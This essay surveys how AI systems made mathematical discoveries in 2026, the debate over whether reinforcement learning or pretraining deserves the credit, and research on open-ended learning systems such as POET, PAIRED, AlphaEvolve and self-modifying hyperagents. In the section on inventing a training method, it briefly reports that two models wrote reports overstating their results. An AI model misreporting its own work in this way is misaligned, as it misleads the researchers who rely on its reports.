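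The inputs here are pairs (*L*, *Q*) that satisfy an equation, and they form a curved surface in five dimensions. The last step keeps only cubics in which the coefficient of *s*²*t* is 1, so that *ad* + *bc* = 1. The surface then has three dimensions and is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Polynomials in three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* describe every point on it, starting with *a* = *x* and *b* = 1 + *xy*, and other polynomials recover the three numbers from the point. Tao calls this step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

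The three inputs now make sense. Under Tao's change of variables, the output (−¼, 0, 0) stands for the cubic *s*²*t* − ¼*t*³, whose factors are *t*, *s* − ½*t* and *s* + ½*t*. Each input takes a different factor as *L*, up to a sign:

| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | *L* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −¼) | *t* | *s*² − ¼*t*² |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − ½*t* | *st* + ½*t*² |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −*s* − ½*t* | −*st* + ½*t*² |

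Students learn about factors and resultants, so the ingredients of this construction are even more familiar than those of the unit distance proof. The new part is noticing that they combine to give exactly what the conjecture ruled out. But the geometric explanation came after the map, and Claude may have found the map another way. If it reasoned about factors, it had a new idea, but if it ran a cleverly restricted computer search, the discovery is closer to Deep Blue's chess. We can't tell which from the formula, because it would be the same either way. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, tried to explain the formula directly and found simple properties that account for which combinations of variables appear in it, but not for their coefficients.

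Most of the later results are poorly described as searches for an example. Only 78 of the 372 problems in the October release (21%) had a counterexample as the answer, and most of the others needed general proofs.

### Methods that surprised specialists

The best evidence for a new method is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI's model produced in the October release. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Proofs in this area often use a *code*, which writes an answer with enough repetition that a checker can catch a false one by reading only a few symbols. The usual choices include the long code and the more compact short code.

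Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, read the paper on the night of its release. In text messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a "crazy recursive construction". She calls it "alien craziness" and says it is neither the long code nor the short code.

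This is the closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero's unknown corner variation, because an expert who knew the standard methods looked for them and found something else. Her judgment is still a first impression, though. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it, and she thought many of the citations were irrelevant. An idea can seem more foreign than it is when its source is poorly described. She also suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist, so people might eventually have proved the conjecture differently.

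Aaronson highlights another result from the same release, a faster way to multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Doubling the size of the matrices now multiplies the work by about 4.8, down from about 5.2. He says the method is completely different from that of the earlier records. By contrast, many of his colleagues had been getting close to solving another of the problems, about what a simple kind of quantum circuit can compute.

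Mathematicians reacted very differently to the result on the zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how far the primes can deviate from their expected pattern. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis, they all have a real part of exactly ½. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in narrowing slivers at the edges of the strip. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none in the strip have a real part below 1/8. For primes up to 10<sup>24</sup>, this would limit the error in the expected count to very roughly 10<sup>21</sup>, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10<sup>12</sup>.

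The mathematician Frank Calegari called this a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". But Leech and colleagues, considering the originality of its ideas, quote a commentator's verdict of "nothing much" and add a question mark. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Both verdicts can be right, since Calegari was judging how surprising the theorem was, and the commentator how surprising the proof was. In Go, the result and the method were usually surprising together, because a new strategy was itself the discovery, whereas in mathematics a model can prove an unexpected theorem using methods that specialists recognise.

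It is too early to say which kind of proof the Riemann hypothesis received. The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Alpöge chose this analogy and guided the early work, but by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end. Claude suggested repeating a certain step about √*X* times to handle a sum of length *X*, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with help from AI, still relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and until they do, nobody can say with much confidence how many of the ideas are new.

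### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at inventing methods for training AI systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which language models were asked to invent such a method and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. A person had recently found a good one, which two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models scored higher, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

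One task can't show that models are bad at inventing things outside mathematics, and OpenAI's October results came from a stronger, unreleased model. But the contrast fits the earlier argument about reward. A model can check a proof with little compute, whereas each trial of a new training method takes a lot, and a small improvement may be luck. There have also been far more mathematics problems than open-ended research projects available for RL.

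### Whether reinforcement learning deserves the credit

AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, so its new corner variation must have come from that. The main idea in a language model's proof, however, could have come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, a large number of attempts, the software around the model or the person using it.

OpenAI described the model that solved the unit distance problem as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given a *scaffold* (software that organises a model's work) for searching through proof strategies. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the paper has no human authors, although one person ran the model and two others checked the proof. OpenAI's description makes a specialised search like AlphaProof's an unlikely explanation. It leaves open how much RL the model had and how many of its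 training problems were mathematical, so the model could still have practised on a great deal of mathematics.

Pretraining is a serious alternative to RL as an explanation for these discoveries. The unit distance proof needed deep knowledge of both number theory and geometry, which few people have, and a model that has read the literature of both fields has an advantage before any RL begins. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026 after two years of difficulty. He guesses from the labels on a chart that the improved model, or a close relative, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids on which OpenAI published a proof in September. Even if he is right, developers would have applied RL to that model as well.

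A third possibility is that the developers made many attempts. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, so the published results are the successes from a much longer list. In August, OpenAI had released solutions to ten problems and said that each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

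Sampling on a huge scale is probably not the main explanation for the October results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, on average, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much, all 4,000 problems together cost at most about $4 million. At that price, the model must have had a reasonable chance of finding each proof it found, and would not have found an idea with a one-in-a-billion chance. The zeta-function result is an exception, because OpenAI says it didn't come from the standard procedure.

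Scaffolds matter more in other cases. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the existing human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Similar scaffolds can also help with new proofs, because a model that can check its own work can identify which parts to redo.

People also supplied ideas. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and a less expert user might not have got Claude started in the right direction. It is less clear where the ideas in the Navier–Stokes proof came from. Before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for a year with help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *anaguma's Shortform*, a series of forum posts that began in 2024, reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI's researchers whether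 the model had been trained on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. His question doesn't show that it had been. But if a model has seen people's unpublished drafts, outsiders can't tell its ideas from theirs.

The case for RL rests mainly on how the models work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed that rewarding correct answers can teach a pretrained model to reason at length and to correct itself. Without these habits, a model that wrote millions of tokens would probably lose track of the problem. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who studied the unit distance proof, says that AI systems can try all the known methods and can also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed". One would expect training on long problems with a reward at the end to produce this kind of persistence. If RL is the source, it would be necessary for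 the discoveries even if the individual ideas came from pretraining.

Similar results from different companies don't separate these explanations. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture says that circuits built from additions and multiplications need to grow faster than any polynomial to calculate a quantity called the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two proofs give different lower limits on the size of the circuit for an *n* × *n* table:

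$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\,\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)} \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\,\Omega(\log^{5/4} n)}$$

Here Ω means "at least a constant multiple of" for large *n*, so Anthropic's limit is stronger. The different limits suggest that neither company merely copied the other's argument, and that this ability doesn't depend on a secret held by one company. But both companies use pretraining, RL and large amounts of computing power, and any of the three could explain either proof.

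A direct test would compare a pretrained model with the same model at several stages of RL, giving each version the same open problems, tools and number of tokens. If the pretrained model sometimes found the key idea but failed to finish the proof, RL would have improved its persistence and accuracy. If the idea appeared only after RL, and never in larger samples from the pretrained model, the parallel with AlphaGo Zero would be much stronger. Neither company published such a comparison with its proofs. Only ten of the proofs in the October release came with their prompts and a summary of what the model had tried, so outsiders can't trace where the ideas in most of the proofs first appeared.

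## Whether lasting novelty needs tasks that are not fixed in advance

The mathematical proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked, and AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences came from a game that people had invented. Some researchers think that a system limited to tasks like these will eventually run out of discoveries, and that it can keep finding new things only if it also keeps inventing new tasks.

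A fixed game can run out of new strategies to discover, as tic-tac-toe does once a program plays it perfectly. Go is far too large for that to have happened yet. Its more serious limit is breadth, because everything AlphaGo Zero discovers will be about Go, however long it trains. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task like Go will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. Their example of a process without this limit is evolution, which produced both the problem of reaching leaves on tall trees and the giraffes that solve it, and has kept producing new problems and solutions for more than a billion years.

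### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers call such a process *open-ended*. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer. The system produces a series of *artifacts*, such as successive versions of a Go program. The observer studies the first *t* of them and then tries to predict a later one, number *T*. The error of that prediction is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and 𝔼 is its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

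$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Novel:}&\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]\\
\text{Learnable:}&\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line means that wherever the observer stops studying the series, some later artifact will always be harder to predict. The second means that studying more of the series always makes later artifacts easier to predict.

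A television showing random noise fails the first condition. The observer soon learns how the noise behaves on average, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the pictures stay new, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so this case fails the second condition.

A system that keeps repeating the same strategies also fails to produce lasting novelty. Suppose self-play at rock-paper-scissors produces a version that always plays rock, then one that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, so training seems to be making steady progress. But once the observer has seen the cycle repeat, the observer can predict every later version.

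Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers. Its successive versions played winning moves that professionals thought unlikely. People could learn from those moves and still lose to later versions. Taken literally, the definition requires novelty to last forever. No finite game can provide that, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit.

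Hughes and colleagues don't count a language model trained on a fixed collection of text as open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would find nothing new in the model's output. A person might never notice this, since nobody can remember that much text. The argument doesn't cover a model that can test its ideas against something outside its training data, such as a proof checker. Hughes and colleagues see such checks as a way to make language models open-ended.

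### POET: courses that evolve with the walkers

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses, and it invents the courses as it goes. It starts with one flat course and one walker with random weights, then repeats three steps:

1. Create: it makes random changes to existing courses, such as a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps a new course only if the parent course's walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which means that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
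2. Train: each walker practises on its own course.
3. Transfer: POET tries each walker on the other courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

Transferring walkers between courses was essential. In one run, the walker on a flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

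They also trained new walkers directly on courses POET had invented and solved. A score of 230 counts as success, but the best of five attempts on each of three courses scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle. Training on a series of gradually harder courses leading to the target helped with the easier targets but not with the harder ones. POET could solve these courses partly because it wasn't training walkers specifically for them, so its walkers picked up skills that a direct route would have missed. The comparison somewhat favours POET because it used only courses POET had already solved.

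POET did not keep producing novelty indefinitely. Its developers later measured this by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard and that some walker eventually solved, a measure that *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) explains. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because the original system could build only a few kinds of obstacle, with regular shapes. An improved version that could create a much wider range of landscapes showed little sign of slowing down during its runs.

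### PAIRED: rewarding tasks that are hard but possible

POET creates tasks at random and discards the unsuitable ones, which wastes a lot of computation. A network could learn to design tasks instead, but if it is rewarded when the agent fails, it will learn to design impossible ones, such as a maze with the exit walled off.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solve this by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. Both try the same maze, and their method, PAIRED, rewards the designer with the difference between their scores, called the *regret*:

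$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score 0, or for a maze that both agents solve equally well. Quick solutions score higher, so it gets the most reward for a maze that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist can't solve. This favors the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves. SPADE, which rewards a language model for environments where a hint raises its score, later used a similar idea.

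The researchers tested the trained agents on two difficult human-designed mazes. PAIRED's agents solved the first in 40% of trials and the second in 18%. Agents whose designer was rewarded for their failures succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. With 50 trials per maze, 18% is only nine successes, but the agents had never trained on a human-designed maze.

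Regret can still reward a bad task. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Suppose each agent gets four attempts at a task where success is pure luck, with a 50% chance on each attempt. The antagonist will succeed at least once 94% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, even though there is nothing to learn.

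### XLand: one agent for many games

POET produces agents that are each good at their own course, whereas DeepMind built XLand to train a single agent that could play games it had never seen. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D world in which each task consists of a landscape containing objects, a goal for each player, and the other players' policies. The goals use a few simple relations, such as being near something, seeing it or holding it. In hide and seek, one player earns rewards for seeing the opponent and the other for not being seen. Joining such relations with "and" and "or" gives an enormous number of games.

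The system chose training tasks according to how well its agents were doing. It trained several generations of agents, each of which first learned from the previous generation and then played against that generation's policies. Reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce an agent that could handle the whole range of tasks.

After playing about 700,000 different games, the agent could earn some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. This is a low standard, since an agent can earn some reward without playing well. The agent's general habits are more interesting. For instance, when it didn't know how to reach a goal, it experimented until it recognised that it had succeeded.

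*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a later agent, AdA, and a richer world with extra rules that could be hidden from the players. Hughes and colleagues count 25 billion possible tasks but report that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. A larger network and a larger set of tasks each helped, so the original sizes of both probably limited its progress. The tasks are also less varied than the count of 25 billion suggests, because many will differ only in details.

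### AlphaEvolve: language models as the source of variation

Small random changes work for obstacle courses, but a random change to a computer program usually breaks it. A language model has read a great deal of code and can suggest changes that make sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this to search for better programs, in a loop that *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* both describe:

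1. A person supplies a function that scores any program for the problem.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
3. The system runs each new program and scores it.
4. The programs and their scores go into a database, which supplies the examples for the next round.

The language model's weights never change, so this isn't reinforcement learning. Everything the system learns is stored in the database. The system scores each program by running it, so if the model wrongly predicts that a change is an improvement, the score will show the error.

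AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery, announced in 2025, is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method, which dates from 1969, needs 49. The saving is small, but people had studied the problem for decades.

Similar systems have since become cheap. The Zarankiewicz paper reports new bounds on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, for a total of $28. Its system was a single script that repeatedly prompted a language model to improve the current best program and kept no archive of earlier ones. An archive is therefore not always necessary, at least when there is a good program to start from and each improvement leads to the next.

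Some researchers have tried to get more out of each attempt. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that predicts why a change should help and then studies where it failed. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model. FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, needed about two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing for one of its results, but the problems were different, so the comparison is only rough. *LabBook* (2026) lists other successors that change how the search picks programs to build on or how it keeps them varied.

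A higher score doesn't always mean a better program. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The programs grew more complicated and their scores rose, but they improved less on separate test data than the scores indicated. The team repeatedly had to find out why and adjust the setup.

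AlphaEvolve also produces new solutions to tasks that people have set, which makes it more similar to AlphaGo Zero than to POET.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was worthwhile. Finding such proofs is impractical. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of proving it will help.

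The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own software, while the language model stays the same. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. An agent that programs better should also be better at improving its own code, so the gains could build on each other.

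*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's score on a programming benchmark called Polyglot rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in 80 rounds. On the 50 tasks used to guide the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%, so part of the improvement was specific to those tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists what the machine invented, including more precise file editing, a way to rank several possible fixes, and a way to use its own history when writing a new fix. These ideas are sensible, but engineers already build similar features into coding agents. Some of the key ideas came through lower-scoring agents, which a system that kept only its best agent would have discarded. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants do.

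The original machine uses a hand-written procedure, designed for programming, to decide what each agent should improve. Zhang and colleagues put this procedure inside the code that the agent can edit. They call the result a *hyperagent* because it can change both how it does a task and how it improves itself. On Polyglot, it did about as well as the original machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7%. They then tested it on predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

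| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the gains. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and much of the early progress came from fixing that. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted machine was not statistically significant, though matching it without hand-adaptation is useful.

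The robot results include a modest example of a better strategy. The task was to get the robot's body as high as possible. The hand-adapted machine often wrote rewards that taught the robot to stand tall, while the hyperagents almost always wrote ones that taught it to jump.

Zhang and colleagues also applied hyperagents trained on these two tasks to a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The untrained improvement procedure had made no progress on this task in a typical run of 50 rounds, but the trained one produced much better graders. It had learned methods that help with any task, such as keeping a memory and recording which changes worked. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at improving itself, although only over short runs.

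### What still stays fixed

People fixed a part of each of these systems that limits what it can find: the list of obstacles in POET, the physics and relations in XLand, and the scoring function in AlphaEvolve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, language models and scoring methods never changed, and that they haven't shown that improvement can continue indefinitely. POET and AdA suggest that these limits matter in practice, because both slowed down as they exhausted the possibilities in their worlds.

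One reply is that fixed rules can still allow an unlimited supply of tasks. A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, but there are infinitely many theorems to prove. Hyperagents are written in Python, which can express any program. A system that invents its own theorems or programs therefore wouldn't run out of possible tasks the way the original POET did.

A system that invents its own tasks could easily run out of worthwhile ones. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system for mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems. Their definition of open-endedness doesn't prevent this by itself, because it leaves the observer to decide which features are worth predicting. They suggest using language models to guide the search, since these models have learned from human text what people find interesting.

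This should help filter out trivial tasks, but it brings back the weaknesses of model judges, such as being easy to fool. These weaknesses do less harm if the judge only chooses which theorems to attempt and a proof checker decides whether the proofs are valid. A poor choice then wastes computing power but doesn't teach the system anything false.

It is also unclear whether the gains would continue in a longer run. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds and the hyperagents for about 100, while POET took about 20,000 to level off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that this kind of self-improvement has no historical precedent to base a forecast on. The fixed language model in these experiments probably limits the gains, because better software can help a model use its knowledge but can't supply all the knowledge it lacks.

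So far, AI systems have not needed to invent their own tasks to make discoveries. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaEvolve and the models behind the 2026 proofs found things that were new to people while working on tasks that people had chosen. POET, PAIRED, XLand and the language models that write their own training problems have mostly found things that were new to them but not to people. This second group worked in much simpler worlds, so its results are weak evidence of what a larger system could do, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence hopes to build.

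People also still have plenty of problems for models to work on, including the more than 3,600 that OpenAI's model left unsolved in October. Tasks that models set themselves will matter more if those problems run low, or in fields where the hard part is thinking of the right question.

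## How forecasts of an AlphaZero-style leap have fared

In 2025, several researchers publicly forecast how far reinforcement learning (RL) would take language models. Some of those forecasts can be checked against the mathematical results of 2026. The optimists were right that models would make striking discoveries. It is harder to tell whether RL was the cause, as they predicted, because the pretrained models that RL starts from also improved sharply that year.

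### Two forecasts of a "move 37"

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out, Andrej Karpathy posted about "move 37", which he used as a general term for an action found by trial and error that surprises experts and later looks brilliant. He thought only large-scale RL, not imitation, could produce one. He believed no language model had made such a discovery yet, but that the technology seemed to be heading that way.

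Karpathy's forecast has held up well, though it could hardly have failed by now because he gave no date. Dana Moshkovitz reacted to the strange code in the Unique Games proof much as the commentators reacted to move 37. Karpathy's claim that only RL could produce such results remains untested, since the models behind the 2026 proofs were also trained on a vast amount of mathematics.

Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo Zero and MuZero before moving to Anthropic, said in an October 2025 interview with the investor Matt Turck that he expected models to be capable of Nobel-level discoveries by about 2027 or 2028. The 2026 proofs don't settle this, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but if solving a problem of similar standing counts, he was too cautious. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture seven months after the interview, and six months after that, Levent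 Alpöge announced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. His forecast is still open in chemistry and medicine, where a discovery usually needs experiments.

### Ord's estimate of what RL costs

Toby Ord published the most detailed opposing case on 20 October 2025. He accepts that RL can find methods beyond a system's training data, but argues that each further gain in language models takes far too much compute.

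Ord started from two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show its score on the AIME mathematics competition as OpenAI increased either the time it spent thinking or the amount of RL in its training. His calculation has three steps:

1. With 100 times as much computing power for thinking, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
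2. With 100 times as much computing power for RL, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase.
3. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. A rise from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much RL.

A later chart for o3 showed a similar result, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000-fold. Without rounding, the first chart implies a factor of about 4,300 and the second about 7,400, so 10,000 is somewhat high but the right order of magnitude.

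Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Earlier research suggested that matching such a step by thinking longer would take about 1,000 times as much computing power. Doubling the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, gives 1,000,000 times as much RL to match the same step.

RL had seemed cheap only because developers started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. If the two cost the same, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a factor of 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI as a sign that Grok 4's RL already cost as much as its pretraining in July 2025. He thought there might be one more affordable tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. After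 that, most gains would have to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

The estimate describes only one company's methods at one time, and better training methods could give a steeper line. Ord also had to infer the scale of the o1 charts, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from their computing-power axes.

By Ord's own account, RL allowed the model to make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. Some of the gain from longer thinking, including the persistence that long proofs need, is therefore due to RL, so it is also misleading to treat the two as alternatives.

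Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes how much of the progress came from spending more on thinking. A reader's comment on the post suggests checking whether the cost of running models on test tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If a model costs twice as much to run but does twice as much work, the work hasn't become more expensive. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000, which also suggests that long thinking is still affordable, even for research mathematics.

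Ord's exchange rate between RL and thinking may still be roughly right, but his expectation that progress would slow has held up less well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, points out that Anthropic's models started improving about twice as fast in late 2025, around the time Ord was writing. Ord had also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but it started improving again in 2026.

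### What ten times more computing power buys

AlphaZero also needed ever larger increases in computing power for the same gain. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, describe how its playing strength γ grows with the computing power *C* used in training:

$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{Elo} = 400\log_{10}\gamma + \text{constant}$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds the same number of Elo points, 400α. If α is 0.5, for example, each increase adds 200 points, enough for the new version to win about 76% of its games against the old one.

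The pattern can break even in games. In Oware and checkers, Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero got stronger as they enlarged its network, then abruptly got weaker. In these games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so the program sees those endings very often. The larger networks became better at judging the endings and worse at judging the early positions, which matter more. Being close to perfect play doesn't explain the decline, since Oware programs with different training settings became stronger still.

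For language models, the standard study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Khatri and colleagues published in October 2025, the same month as Ord's estimate. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on RL and found that the share of problems solved, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the share solved before RL, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the computing power that brings the model halfway from *R*<sub>0</sub> to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

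This looks very different from AlphaZero's steady gains, partly because the units differ. Elo has no upper limit, while the share of problems solved can't exceed 100%. AlphaZero's win rate against an opponent that never improves also levels off, following the same formula with *R*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *A* = 1 and *B* = α. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two for an exponent of 0.5. The opponent is as strong as AlphaZero is in the first row, and the language model starts from zero with a ceiling of 60%.

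| Computing power | AlphaZero's Elo gain | Win rate against the fixed opponent | Problems solved by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 200 | 76% | 46% |
| 100 | 400 | 91% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 97% | 58% |

AlphaZero and this language model differ mainly in their ceilings. AlphaZero would eventually beat the fixed opponent almost every time, whereas the language model would leave 40% of the problems unsolved however long the same training continued. Ten times more RL improves a model greatly in the middle of its curve but hardly at all near the top.

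Khatri and colleagues found that larger models and some training methods reach a higher ceiling, while many other choices affect only how quickly a model reaches its ceiling. With their best method, the early part of a run predicted the rest well, up to 100,000 hours of chip time. A developer can therefore use the curve to predict the effect of more of the same training, but not of a better method or a better pretrained model.

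Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". In such a climb, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount to performance, as it does for AlphaZero. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve described by Khatri and colleagues, because the middle of that curve is almost straight when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Ord assumes that o1's straight lines were also the middle of such a curve. A straight stretch gives little idea of how far performance is from its ceiling.

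Neither kind of curve directly measures discovery. A model could gain 20 points by making fewer arithmetic mistakes, and a small rise from 55% to 58% could include the one problem that needed a new idea.

### Why RL worked better than expected

By September 2026, many researchers were asking why RL had worked so well. Patel discussed the question with Beren Millidge, Charlie O'Neill and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines.

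O'Neill thinks smooth curves hide sudden jumps on single tasks. Because the jumps come at different times, the average over dozens of tasks looks like steady progress. If he is right, the average curve is a poor guide to when a model will learn any particular skill, including one that leads to a new strategy.

Dwarkesh pointed out that the ratings of chess programs rose fairly steadily from the 1980s, but their results against people changed abruptly. A program's expected score against a champion rises from about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower to about 91% when it is rated 400 points higher. Programs can therefore pass human ability abruptly without a sudden increase in the rate of progress.

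Millidge gave much of the credit to the strong models that RL starts from. According to 张, he also said that a model trained indefinitely from the same pretrained base eventually levels off, which is why developers keep training new bases. This fits the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' curves. O'Neill described the history of language models as a series of curves that level off. Pretraining brought diminishing returns, then RL started a new curve that also brought diminishing returns, and together the curves looked like a straight line.

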